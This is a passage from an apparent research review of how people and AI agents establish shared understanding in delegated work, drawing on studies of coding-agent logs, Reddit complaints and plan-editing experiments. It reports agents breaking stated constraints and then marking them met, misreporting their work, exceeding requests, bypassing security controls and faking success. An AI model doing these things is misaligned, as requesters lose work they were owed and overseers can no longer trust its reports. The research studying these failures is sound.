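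The sales report shows how the remaining costs can add up. Leaving out the word "fiscal" saved the requester about a second. When the agent chose January, it could not see the requester frown, and the requester could not point to the right column. In the morning the requester reads a clear report with correct sums, and has to notice that its first quarter ends in March when it should end in April. The correction takes one sentence, and the agent can easily redo the work. But the requester then has to wait for the new version, read it, and make sure nothing else has changed. If nobody notices the mistake, it affects whoever relies on the figures.

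### Coming back to the work

People reading email already have to make an effort to remember what a message is answering. When they work with an agent, the work has also changed since they last saw it. Hapuarachchi and Edwards (2026), in *Omo*, describe someone who asks an agent to preserve line breaks in a worksheet's preview and in its exported PDF, and then goes to a meeting. An hour later the agent reports that it has finished, but it has fixed only the preview. To continue, the person has to remember the request, notice that the PDF hasn't been fixed, and decide what to say next.

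Hapuarachchi and Edwards distinguish between keeping the agent running, finding its work again, and recovering the goal and state of the work. Existing tools keep agents running well, and lists of sessions help people find the work, but recovering the goal remains difficult. Their software gives each project a fixed place, such as a room in Minecraft, in the hope that returning there will help people remember the work. They have planned a study but have no results yet. In one of their screenshots, the label beside an agent still reads "working" after the agent has reported that it is done, so even a simple status display can mislead a returning requester.

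Long and colleagues found that these difficulties were common among developers running several coding agents at once. Of 16 developers they surveyed at one company, 11 said they missed changes in an agent's status, 11 spent effort reconstructing progress, and 15 struggled to reconstruct the agents' decisions. In separate interviews with 14 experienced users, one could not remember what they had told an agent when they returned to it. Others discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer to a question nobody had seen.

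The 16 developers then worked on two small projects, one with their usual kind of tools and one with a system that planned the work, kept logs and showed which agents needed attention. They averaged 5.7 of six tasks in up to 20 minutes with the new system, compared with 4.2 without it. They rated how well they noticed that an agent had finished or needed them at 6.2 out of 7, up from 3.6. Their ratings of how successfully they redirected agents barely changed, from 3.9 to 4.1, and their sense of control did not reliably improve either.

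The system seems to have made it easier to find out that an agent needed something, but not much easier to understand or change what the agent was doing. The developers stayed at their desks throughout and did not have to review the finished code, so the study provides little evidence about someone who comes back the next morning and has to judge the result.

Answering an agent's question can also take a lot of time if the person has moved on to other work. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from interruptions when fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes when working on architecture or security. A one-word answer about fiscal quarters might therefore disrupt the requester's work for much longer than it takes to type. If they do not see the question until morning, the agent may spend the whole night waiting.

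Clark and Brennan say that letters and email have no delay costs, because nobody notices a pause that would be awkward in conversation. That fits a requester who is asleep, but not one who is waiting for an agent to finish. Pu and colleagues' interviewees could not predict whether a task would take seconds or an hour. Eleven of the 12 switched to other work while they waited, and seven turned to their phones or social media, often for longer than they intended.

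Pu and colleagues built a second chat that sits beside the main one, follows the agent's work and points out decisions the user never specified. They tested it with 16 people who used an agent to build a web application and make a video. It helped participants notice gaps in their instructions that they would otherwise have found only in the finished output. It also increased their mental workload, partly because they had to work out how its suggestions related to the main task. The requester still has to do some reading to find a misunderstanding early, and this method requires them to be at the screen.

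*Calm Agent* (2026) argues that agents should be designed for tasks that may run for hours while the user attends to them for only seconds at a time. It recommends letting a returning user see where the task stands without going through its full history. This is sensible, since rereading everything would use up much of the time saved by delegating, but it is a design proposal rather than a finding.

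### What each side has to convey

The eleven costs arise whatever the partners are discussing. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) build on Clark and Brennan's work to ask what a user and an agent need to tell each other. They describe twelve challenges, based on their experience with agents and earlier research rather than a new experiment.

The user has to tell the agent the goal, any preferences about how to reach it, and what to do differently next time. For the sales report, the goal includes fiscal quarters, a preference might be to leave the original records untouched, and the feedback might be to use fiscal quarters from now on. The agent has to tell the user what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing, whether it has changed anything along the way, and whether it has achieved the goal. Four other challenges affect all these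 messages: helping the user verify the agent's behaviour, behaving consistently, choosing the right level of detail, and deciding which past interactions are relevant.

Even telling a user what an agent can do is difficult. Bansal and colleagues asked ChatGPT to chart a public dataset about leaves. ChatGPT could sometimes browse the web, but its tool for running code had no internet access, so it drew the chart from simulated data. A user who knew only that ChatGPT could browse the web would reasonably have expected the real data.

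Once the requester leaves, no one is there to read the agent's messages about what it is doing. The agent can put some of this information in a plan that the requester sees before leaving. Bansal and colleagues also recommend that agents ask permission before expensive or irreversible steps, but if the requester is away overnight, the agent must either get permission in advance or stop until morning. The agent has to put the remaining information in its report, including anything the requester would have noticed by watching.

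A longer report does not necessarily create common ground. In a hypothetical example from Bansal and colleagues, an agent that manages someone's social media sends a notification about every draft and scheduling change. The user overlooks the notification that a post will now coincide with a sensitive industry event, so the change never becomes common ground even though the agent disclosed it.

### When one partner's effort is almost free

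Clark and Brennan wrote about pairs of people, who speak, type and read at broadly similar speeds. The effort of producing words helps keep their messages short. Clark and Brennan observe that people use more words when talking than when typing, and that faster typists are willing to use more than slower ones. An agent can write a page in seconds, so this effort does not limit the length of its messages, but the requester still reads at the same speed.

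This makes "least collaborative effort" harder to apply. If a second of the agent's work counts as much as a second of the requester's, an agent should not do an hour of extra work to save the requester ten minutes, though most requesters would gladly accept that exchange if the computing is cheap. But if the agent's effort has no weight, the principle only minimizes the requester's effort and no longer describes a balance between partners. Imai and colleagues' formula in effect leaves out the agent's effort, counting the agent's words only as a burden on the person who reads them.

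Because an agent can easily do extra work, it can handle doubts in ways that would be absurd between colleagues. If it were unsure whether "quarterly" meant fiscal or calendar quarters, it could prepare both versions overnight and label them clearly. The requester would pick one in the morning, with no interruption and no second wait. This works because there is only one doubt, which the requester can settle by glancing at the labels. If the agent were also unsure whether to include refunds and whether to round the totals, it would need eight versions to cover every combination, and choosing among them could take longer than answering three questions. Some actions do not allow alternatives at all. For example, an agent cannot send a client two contradictory emails and let the requester choose between them the next day.

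## Misunderstandings found in real delegated work

If the sales report wrongly gives totals for calendar quarters, the requester cannot tell from the totals alone whether the agent misread "quarterly", because the same error could have other causes.

| Explanation | What happened |
|---|---|
| The agent misread the request | The request said "quarterly", and the agent took this to mean calendar quarters. |
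| The agent understood but did not comply | The request said "fiscal quarters, starting in February", and the agent used calendar quarters anyway. |
| The agent lacked the ability | The agent tried to select February to April but could not get the date filter to work. |
| The requester changed their mind | The request said "calendar quarters", and the requester decided on fiscal ones after seeing the report. |

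Only the misreading is plainly a failure of grounding. A quick question the evening before would have prevented it, but would not have helped with a faulty date filter. To measure how often requesters and agents misunderstand each other, researchers have to separate these cases, which isn't always possible from records of real work.

It is especially hard to tell whether an agent misread a request or the requester changed their mind. Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Programming by Chat*, studied 11,579 sessions in which developers used chat assistants inside their code editors. The developers rarely described the whole task at the start and refined their requests as they saw results. Many corrections may therefore be new requests. A requester who sees sales by region and then asks for sales by product may have thought of the second breakdown only after seeing the first, rather than having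 been misunderstood or changed their mind.

Outright changes of goal seem less common. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from developers who let a tool publish them. A language model sorted the sessions by how the user behaved. It labelled the user a "mind changer" in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code that the developer kept, and in 8.0% of the others.

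A user's change of mind can still lead to a grounding failure if the agent keeps using the old request. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, built dialogues in which a user revises a task before the model carries it out. Eight models fully solved fewer tasks this way than when they got the final version in a single message. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, also found a substantial drop with simulated users.

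### When an agent breaks an instruction it has received

An agent may understand the instruction "leave the original records untouched" and edit them anyway. On one view, grounding has succeeded but the agent has failed to comply.

In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) had seven language models write proposals for 38 research briefs, each with hard constraints such as limits on resources. Kruthof then used scripted messages to press the models to make the proposal more novel, strengthen the design or add another component. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof separately asked the models to restate the constraints, and they did so almost perfectly.

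Yet many final proposals stretched or broke those constraints. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, this happened in 7.9% of GPT-5.4's runs and 93.4% of Llama-3.3-70B's. A second judge, GPT-5.4, gave every model a higher rate. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but both judges' scores showed that the pressure made models less likely to keep to the brief.

The brief was still in the conversation, so the models had not simply lost it. But restating a constraint is weak evidence of understanding it, for the reason Traum gave about people who repeat a speaker's words. A model could repeat a spending limit without working out that one more component would exceed it. It could also misread what the user cared about most by taking "add one more component" as permission to relax the limit.

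An agent that breaks an instruction causes a misunderstanding if it doesn't tell the requester. Kruthof examined 282 cases in which a commercial model had departed from a constraint. In 257 of them, the model acknowledged the constraint in its final message but did not renegotiate it, and in 223 it marked the constraint as met, sometimes with a hedge. A requester who reads such a message is mistaken about their common ground with the agent. If the agent wrote "I used calendar quarters because I couldn't find the fiscal calendar", it would still have broken the instruction, but the requester would know.

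### What developers objected to

Much of the evidence about real work comes from a study of 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 software projects (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The sessions came from logs that developers had put in public repositories and from an earlier release of the SWE-chat collection. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* counts episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, but only if the developer corrected the agent or objected.

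GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and recorded possible episodes, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, it discarded the records that the quotations did not support, which left 16,118 of 29,896. In many of the discarded records, the model had reported that the agent skipped a step, when the step might just not have appeared in the log. In others, the developer had never objected.

Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% to be genuine. They also checked 30 sessions for missed episodes and gave the method an average of 1.77 out of 2 for coverage.

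Tang and colleagues sorted the episodes into seven main forms. An episode can have more than one form, so the percentages add up to more than 100. The last column shows which of the four explanations above apply to each form.

| Form | All | Editor | Command line | Closest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violated a stated constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% | Did not comply |
| Misread the developer's intent | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% | Misread the request |
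| Reported its own work inaccurately | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% | None: concerns what was done |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% | Lacked the ability |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% | Lacked the ability, or acted too soon |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% | Partly misread the request |
| Ran a faulty command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% | Lacked the ability |

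By these figures, misread intent accounts for about a quarter of the problems and broken constraints for 38.33%. The line between the two categories is less clear than the table suggests. The constraint label is meant for instructions that the developer stated literally. But in the paper's example, a developer wanted help with passwordless login, and the agent's changes to the cloud configuration destroyed existing user data. According to the paper, the agent should have inferred the constraint once the loss became visible. Some of those broken constraints may therefore be failures to recognise something the developer hadn't stated.

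The causes are harder to establish. The most common label, "instruction-following failure" (36.49% of episodes), means that the agent ignored a clear instruction and the log does not show why. In another 26.85% of episodes, the log did not reveal a cause, and in 15.36% the developer's instruction was underspecified. Less common causes included acting before checking the project (11.11%) and losing track of something said earlier (4.30%). Two researchers who labelled the same 100 episodes agreed on the cause only 65% of the time.

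Underspecified instructions mattered most where the agent misread the developer's intent, accounting for 44.10% of those episodes. In one, a developer asked, "could we paginate?" The agent said it would add pagination and make the page scrollable, then built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls. When the developer asked how to get to the next page, the agent said there was no need because the page already had "infinite scroll pagination".

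The agent's first reply repeated the developer's term, which fit either design. The word "scrollable" was a better clue, but the developer didn't question it. The developer's question about the next page showed that the two had different designs in mind. The agent could have cleared up the misunderstanding then, but it treated the question as a request for help using the page.

Another developer asked why slide 2 of a presentation was in landscape format. The agent took this as a complaint and changed the shape of the slides, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in widescreen landscape. A quick answer would have let the developer say whether anything needed changing, though the agent's guess was plausible because people often phrase requests as questions. Tang and colleagues labeled this episode as both going beyond the request and misreading intent. Both labels applied in 39.29%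 of the episodes where an agent did more than the developer had asked.

Inaccurate reports cause misunderstandings about what the agent did rather than what the requester wanted. In one episode, a developer asked an agent to check carefully that a task was complete. The agent reported that all ten parts were in place, but the developer then hit an error because a database column was missing. More than a quarter of the episodes with inaccurate reports also involved a broken constraint, so the agent had reported meeting a condition that it had not met.

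### Editors and the command line

In an editor, developers tend to work closely with the assistant and make one request after another. At the command line, they tend to hand over broader tasks, and the agent plans and carries out many steps. *Programming by Chat* excluded command-line sessions partly because it treats them as a different way of working.

Command-line sessions are thus closer to the case of a requester who has gone home, but usually not very close. Baumann and colleagues found that the median turn by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasted about 20 seconds and nine in ten took less than 90 seconds, so most of these developers could have seen the result almost at once.

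Constraint violations made up nearly half of the episodes at the command line and about a third in editors. Faulty code made up almost three times as large a share of episodes in editors as at the command line. When an episode damaged code or systems, the damage reached something outside the project, such as a live website, in 7.82% of cases at the command line and 1.60% in editors.

Constraint violations made up a larger share of episodes at the command line, but the overall rates imply fewer violations per developer message there than in editors. Tang and colleagues found 0.051 episodes per message at the command line and 0.132 in editors. Developers may have met fewer problems at the command line, or seen less of what the agent did. A single message may also have set off much more work.

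This comparison cannot establish that broader delegation changes which failures occur, because the two groups used different agents for different tasks, and the command-line sessions came mostly from later months, when models had improved. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison within one of their two data sources and still found the differences, though some were smaller. The differences are therefore unlikely to come only from combining the two sources, but the repeated comparison does not separate the effect of delegating more from the effects of the agent or the task.

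Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per message fell. Constraint violations and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of episodes, while the share involving faulty code, misdiagnosis or going beyond the request shrank. Because episodes became less frequent overall, the growing share of constraint violations does not show that agents broke more constraints than before. Misread intent showed no clear trend within either kind of session. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more effectively than it rewards following instructions or reporting honestly, because tests can check code automatically, but this explanation cannot be tested with their logs.

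### Who corrected the mistakes

In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. However, the developers were usually there to object, unlike a requester who has gone home.

In the log, 9.33% of episodes, or 1,504, were visibly resolved. This doesn't measure how often repair succeeds, because developers are more likely to report that something is still broken than to confirm that it works. In 91.49% of the resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself without being told in 2.99%, or about 45 episodes.

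The last figure almost certainly understates how often agents notice their own mistakes, because Tang and colleagues found episodes through developers' objections. If an agent realised it had misread a request and fixed the work before anyone objected, the study would not have counted it. To measure self-correction, researchers would also need to look for mistakes that nobody complained about.

Agents corrected their own mistakes more often when something other than the developer revealed them. They did so in about a fifth of the resolved episodes involving faulty commands, which often produce an error message at once. An agent that correctly adds up the figures for the wrong three months gets no such message.

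The study also misses problems that developers fixed themselves or never noticed. Baumann and colleagues point out that their collection may omit sessions in which the developer abandoned all of the agent's output. Both studies could therefore miss some of the worst misunderstandings.

Evidence from ordinary chat suggests that silent failures are common. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a language model to look for failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations with a failure, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. In one common pattern, ChatGPT's answer addressed a different goal from the user's but was plausible enough that neither side noticed.

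In conversations where the user wrote more than once, the figure fell to 50%. This lower figure is probably the better guide to longer work, because a user who sends only one message can't complain later. A language model judged what counted as a failure for both figures, and neither comes from delegated tasks.

Counts of visible trouble also depend on how trouble is defined. Baumann and colleagues classified about 46% of users' messages to Claude Code as corrections, rejections or reports that something had failed. Tang and colleagues found about one episode of trouble for every 20 messages at the command line, but they told their model to record only problems that materially held the developer up. Baumann's figure includes a good deal of ordinary steering, and neither figure measures the rate of misunderstanding.

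### Failures that are hard to notice

Session logs capture objections that people make while working with an agent. To study complaints more generally, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (*Babysitting AI Agents*, 2026) analysed 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities. A language model identified 4,367 posts in which someone described an agent carrying out a delegated task in a way they had not expected. The researchers left out complaints that an agent simply wasn't capable enough, so lack of ability is mostly absent from their results.

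They sorted the failures into 23 categories in seven groups. The table gives each group's share of the 6,623 failures that the posts described.

| Group | What the agent does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources (3 categories) | Runs on without progress, uses far more time or money than the task needs, or stops too early | 29.0% |
| Adherence (4) | Breaks an instruction, departs from the expected plan, plans the wrong work, or keeps to a plan after circumstances change | 26.8% |
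| Misrepresentation (4) | Gives a false account of its actions, its working environment, its tools or its sources | 17.3% |
| Autonomy boundaries (6) | Does unrequested work, takes a risky step without asking, bypasses a security control, asks needlessly, acts outside its role, or gives other agents too much work or access | 15.7% |
| Social norms (4) | Sounds too certain, agrees against the evidence, flatters or apologises too much, or overrates its own work | 6.8% |
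| Exposure of information (1) | Discloses information to people or systems that should not have it | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimisation (1) | Appears to succeed without achieving what the user wanted | 1.9% |

The taxonomy describes what the agent did and has no category just for misreading the request, so the same misreading could appear as a bad plan or as unrequested work. This suits people who want to catalogue complaints, but it makes each category's share a poor guide to how often grounding fails.

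The shares also poorly reflect how often people experience each failure. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to recall a time an agent had failed them. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 categories. After participants read short scenarios, every category had at least one person who recognised it from experience. Thirteen of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, though nobody had mentioned it unprompted. How often a category appeared on Reddit had no measurable relation to how many participants had experienced it.

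Between January 2025 and June 2026, adherence failures fell from 31.43% to 20.65% of the failures reported on Reddit. This may not contradict the rise in constraint violations that Tang and colleagues found, because the adherence group also includes bad plans and departures from plans, and complaints about agents wasting time or money took up a growing share of the posts. Neither study measured how often agents break the instructions they receive.

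Each participant rated scenarios from five categories for how serious the failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Across the 23 categories, failures rated more serious were generally also rated harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). The serious, hard-to-notice group included bypassing a security control, taking a risky step without asking, and giving a false account of what the agent had done.

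These ratings are opinions about scenarios, and only 14 to 17 people rated each category. Some participants may have judged a failure more serious because it would be hard to spot. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than those who had not, and generally as easier to notice. Experience may teach people what to look for, but people who had a failure without noticing it would also say they had not experienced it.

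The finding still suggests a particular problem for requesters who are away while the agent works. They can see flattery when they read the agent's reply, but a bypassed security control may appear only in the steps they did not watch. This is an inference from participants' ratings, because the study did not compare people who watched an agent with people who left.

Mittal and colleagues recommend that software show users evidence such as screenshots or short replays, so they don't have to rely on the agent's account. For the sales report, the software could show the first and last dates of the records behind each total. The requester would then see that the first quarter began on 1 January, even if the agent wrote only "Q1" in its report.

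## Unstated requirements and agreement on a plan

The requester in the sales example knew that the company works in fiscal quarters but wrote only "quarterly". Similar gaps led to many of the cases in which coding agents misread a developer's intent. Experiments on conversation suggest that speakers have trouble noticing what they have left out, so advising people to write better requests may not be enough. Some requirements also don't occur to people until they see a result. Many agents now show a plan before they start, partly to catch such gaps while the requester is still there.

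### Why requesters say too little

Speakers have to say enough while also saving effort. Do, Papafragou and Trueswell (2020) explain that speakers can do both by estimating what the listener knows and adjusting what they say to fit, which psychologists call audience design. Someone requesting a sales report can't list everything that matters, from the currency to the treatment of refunds, so they have to guess which details the agent lacks.

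Horton and Keysar (1996), in *When do speakers take into account common ground?*, tested whether speakers consider what their listener can see. A speaker described an object, such as a triangle, to a listener. The speaker could also see a smaller triangle, which was sometimes hidden from the listener. "The big triangle" makes sense only if the listener knows about the small one. According to lecture notes on common ground from the University of Edinburgh, speakers with unlimited time said "big" only when both people could see both triangles, but speakers under time pressure did not take account of what the listener could see.

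Horton and Keysar concluded that speakers first plan an utterance without considering common ground, then check it for problems. Hurrying seems to cut the check short. The same process could explain both their experiment, where private knowledge made a description too specific, and the sales request, where it made one too vague. "Quarterly" looked complete to someone already thinking of fiscal quarters, and a person about to go home is unlikely to check the wording carefully.

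Trying harder not to reveal something may not help. The Edinburgh notes describe a 2012 study by Wardlow Lane and Liersch in which speakers could earn points or cash for not revealing a hidden object. The reward made them more likely to use the word that revealed it.

Writing adds another difficulty. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger et al., 2005) found in five experiments that people overestimate how well they communicate by email. In one, students emailed partners a mix of sarcastic and serious statements. Senders expected their partners to recognise the tone nearly 80% of the time, but the partners did so only a little over half the time, which is close to guessing. Students who spoke the statements aloud were about as confident, but their partners were right about three-quarters of the time.

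Kruger and colleagues blame the difficulty of setting aside one's own perspective. A sender who means a remark sarcastically "hears" the sarcasm when rereading it. A requester who rereads "quarterly" could mentally supply "fiscal" in the same way, although tone is different from a missing fact.

Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) argue in *The closeness-communication bias* that closeness can lead people to overestimate how well they communicate. They studied relationships between people, but someone who has used the same agent for months might also start to assume that it knows what they mean.

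There is also good evidence that people do adapt to what they share with a partner. The tangram pairs shortened their descriptions as they built up shared phrases. The Edinburgh notes report a 2007 study by Horton and Spieler in which young adults gave shorter descriptions to familiar partners. Related work by Horton suggests that some of this adaptation happens automatically through ordinary memory, because being with a particular person brings to mind what one associates with them. Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus, in *The Role Of Perspective In Identifying Domains Of Reference*, found that listeners used the difference between shared and private information as soon as they began working out what a speaker meant.

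People can therefore take a partner's knowledge into account, at least when they have a reasonable idea of what it is, but a requester often has little idea what the agent knows. For example, the requester may not know whether the agent has opened the file that gives the company's fiscal year, and an empty text box won't remind them to mention the fiscal year.

### Requirements that appear with the result

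Better audience design would not help with a requirement the requester hasn't thought of yet. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on people who write programs or spreadsheets for their own use, who tend to discover what they need as they work and build spreadsheets piece by piece. A requester might open the finished sales report, notice that one huge refund distorts April, and only then want refunds in a separate column. The agent could have raised this the evening before only if it had guessed that refunds would matter.

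An agent can deal with the fiscal year by showing how it has interpreted the request. It may have to show part of the result to bring out a requirement that doesn't exist yet. Kumar and colleagues' spreadsheet agent let users run the first few steps of a plan, look at the spreadsheet, and then decide whether to continue. With this feature, the sales requester could have seen one finished quarter before leaving.

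### A plan as evidence of understanding

A plan is stronger evidence than an "okay" of how the agent has interpreted a request, but only if it is specific where the request was vague. For example, "Collect the sales records, total them by quarter, write the report" could refer to calendar or fiscal quarters, whereas "Total the sales for January to March" would let the user spot a misunderstanding immediately.

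A plan lets the requester catch a misreading early, when the agent has done little work and one sentence can correct it. But the plan is also something new that the requester has to understand and accept. If they don't read it, the agent has shown its interpretation, but the two have not agreed on anything.

Doctors face a similar problem when they hand over their patients at the end of a shift. I-PASS, a routine for these handoffs, stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor summarises what they heard, asks questions and restates the main things to do. The outgoing doctor can then correct any misunderstanding before leaving.

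Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, compared error rates before and after nine hospitals introduced I-PASS for doctors training in paediatrics. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events, meaning harm caused by errors, fell by 30%. Spoken handoffs took about as long as before. The programme also included training, observation by senior doctors and a standard format for written handoffs, so the study cannot show how much the restatement contributed. It also had no comparison group of hospitals without the programme.

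The comparison with agents is still useful because the outgoing doctor, like the requester, will not be there to see how the other side interprets the instructions. However, an agent's plan may be long and the requester may be in a hurry, whereas the incoming doctor's summary is short and the outgoing doctor is still there to hear it. Restating an instruction also doesn't guarantee following it, as Kruthof's tests showed.

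*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental Microsoft agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. If a request seems unclear, the agent asks a question. It then writes a plan as a list of plain-language steps, which the user can edit directly or change by sending a message. The agent starts only when the user accepts the plan.

Mozannar and colleagues call this co-planning, and they expected it to do more than settle ambiguities. For example, a user might ask for a charger for their Surface laptop, and the agent might plan to look on Amazon. The request is clear, but the user may know that the official charger is sold only on Microsoft's site. They can add this to the plan, even if they didn't think to mention it in the request.

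In an hour-long study, 12 people used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and working out the savings from annual aquarium passes. They often edited plans before the work began, usually to add personal preferences. One participant found editing a plan easier than creating one from scratch. Several found the plans wordy, and three were disappointed when the agent did not incorporate their changes.

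A plan can hide an assumption even after a user has checked it. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that one participant was not a Washington resident, which affected the ticket price, and the participant had to correct the assumption during the task. Magentic-UI's plans had a median length of two steps on three of the four standard test sets that Mozannar and colleagues used. Short plans are easy to read, but they leave little room to state such assumptions.

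Mozannar and colleagues also tested their agent with simulated users on 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tools. Both the agent and the simulated user ran on GPT-4o, but the simulated user had background information on each task, including a plan written by a person. The agent completed 30.3% of tasks without the simulated user and 51.9% with it. This is some evidence that an agent can benefit from what a knowledgeable partner tells it. It is weak evidence about planning in particular, because the simulated user also helped when the agent got stuck and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks.

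### What planning cost, and what it saved

Kumar and colleagues compared a spreadsheet agent with and without a planning stage. Twenty-four people who used spreadsheets regularly did one task with each version. Half created a personal budget and a schedule, and the other half used large tables of data to choose a holiday and a film. Participants had up to 20 minutes per task, though most were satisfied sooner. The researchers balanced the order of tasks and versions.

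With planning, the agent asked clarifying questions and then presented a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps. If a user ignored a question, the agent made an assumption and included it in the plan rather than asking again. Without planning, the agent started editing the spreadsheet at once. Both versions used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the sessions took place in February 2026.

| Average per task | With planning | Without planning |
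|---|---|---|
| Different requirements the user stated | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Share of requirements given in answer to questions | 44% | 3% |
| Share given after seeing the agent's edits | 14% | 41% |
| Turns spent refining the spreadsheet | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Turns in all | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Time | 10.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Text the agent generated, in tokens | 11,000 | 17,000 |

People stated almost the same number of requirements with or without planning, but with planning they stated many of them earlier. Participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions. Yet 14% of requirements emerged only after the agent had edited the spreadsheet, so questions and a plan did not remove the need to see a result.

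Planning moved effort to the start without reducing it overall. People took 0.8 fewer refinement turns but about 2.5 more turns on everything else, and the whole task took 1.6 minutes longer. The agent generated about a third less text.

The final spreadsheets made with and without planning contained much the same information, though those made without it had more tables, especially in the budget task. Of the 24 participants, 22 were very satisfied with the spreadsheet they had made with planning, and 23 with the one they had made without it. Nineteen said the spreadsheet made with planning was what they were aiming for, and 20 said this of the one made without it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that planning helped people build spreadsheets closer to their goals, but these answers don't support that.

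Participants still preferred planning on most questions about creativity and working with the agent. Fourteen praised being able to edit or rearrange the plan, though only two edited it directly. The researchers demonstrated the planning controls but gave no similar demonstration of the other version, which may partly explain the preference. The preference was also weaker in the data analysis tasks. The nine people who stated the most requirements at the start enjoyed working more without planning. One participant preferred working without it because "You can just change your mind on the fly."

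That is possible only while the user is watching. These participants saw the consequences of a wrong assumption within minutes and could correct it with another message. If the user is away overnight, each round of refinement may take another day, so spending a few extra minutes on questions in the evening would be worthwhile if it avoided most of a round.

Questions asked before the work would probably also bring out requirements early in a longer task, because the requester has to answer them before leaving, but it is unclear whether the saving would be as large. Participants were planning their own budgets and holidays, so they decided what was right and had no outside facts to get wrong. An overnight job may involve many decisions that a seven-step plan does not cover. Requesters who expect to be away might also read the plan more carefully than these participants did, or approve it quickly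 because they want to leave.

### Trust in plausible plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people can spot flaws in a plan. The study divided 248 people into four groups. Two groups could edit the agent's plan before the agent started, and the other two had to use the plan as it was. Within each pair, one group could approve or correct the agent's actions step by step, while the other left them to the agent.

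All participants did the same six everyday tasks in a simulated environment with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old. The agent's original plans were flawed for three tasks and good for the other three. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. He et al. counted trust as well placed when a participant trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one. The ranges below run from the lowest group to the highest.

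| Task | Original plan | Trust in the plan well placed | Task carried out correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 11–27% | 0–13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 11–21% | 66–78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 3–10% | 36–52% |
| Change an alarm | Good | 80–97% | 75–95% |
| Book flights | Good | 82–90% | 90–98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 75–85% | 3–23% |

Most people trusted every plan, which was sensible when the plan was good. Their trust in flawed plans seems worrying, but those figures need careful interpretation. The agent paid the credit card bill correctly at least two-thirds of the time, so people who expected a flawed plan to work for that task were often right.

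The currency task is the clearest case of misplaced trust. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars, and the plan put both transactions in one step, but the agent could take only one action per step. In the groups that could not change the plan, the agent always missed a transaction, yet 80–89% of people trusted it. When people could split the step, the success rate rose only to 10–13%, although the tutorial had explained the one-action limit.

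The currency plan covered both transactions, so it was reasonable evidence that the agent had understood the request. But only someone who remembered the rule could tell from the plan that the agent could not carry it out. For the trip to Japan, the plan was good, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Groups that could check its actions succeeded in 22–23% of cases, compared with 3–6% in the groups that could not. A requester who approves a plan and then leaves loses the chance to check the agent's actions.

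Letting people edit plans did not reliably make them better judges. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, but their edits slightly lowered the average quality of the good plans and reduced the success rate in the alarm task. Editing did improve the currency plan, which had an obvious structural fault. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

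These plans came from an old model, and newer models make fewer such mistakes. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans out of 200, and another 16 that the software could not read. GPT-5-mini produced five faulty plans and no unreadable ones. Requesters now have less reason to look for broken steps. But a well-formed plan can still use the wrong kind of quarter, and someone who has approved many good plans may be less inclined to check for that mistake.

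### Ways to change a plan

He, Kim and colleagues also compared ways of correcting a plan. Thirteen people at an industry research lab repaired plans that could contain errors, then used them to answer questions such as how many chapters the Harry Potter books have on average. The plans appeared as diagrams, with a box for each step and lines showing which steps used results from other steps.

Each participant answered four questions with a basic system and four with an advanced one. In the basic system, they could edit boxes and lines by hand or message the model to have it rewrite the whole plan. In the advanced system, they could also ask the model to rewrite only a selected part of the plan, or to merge or split steps.

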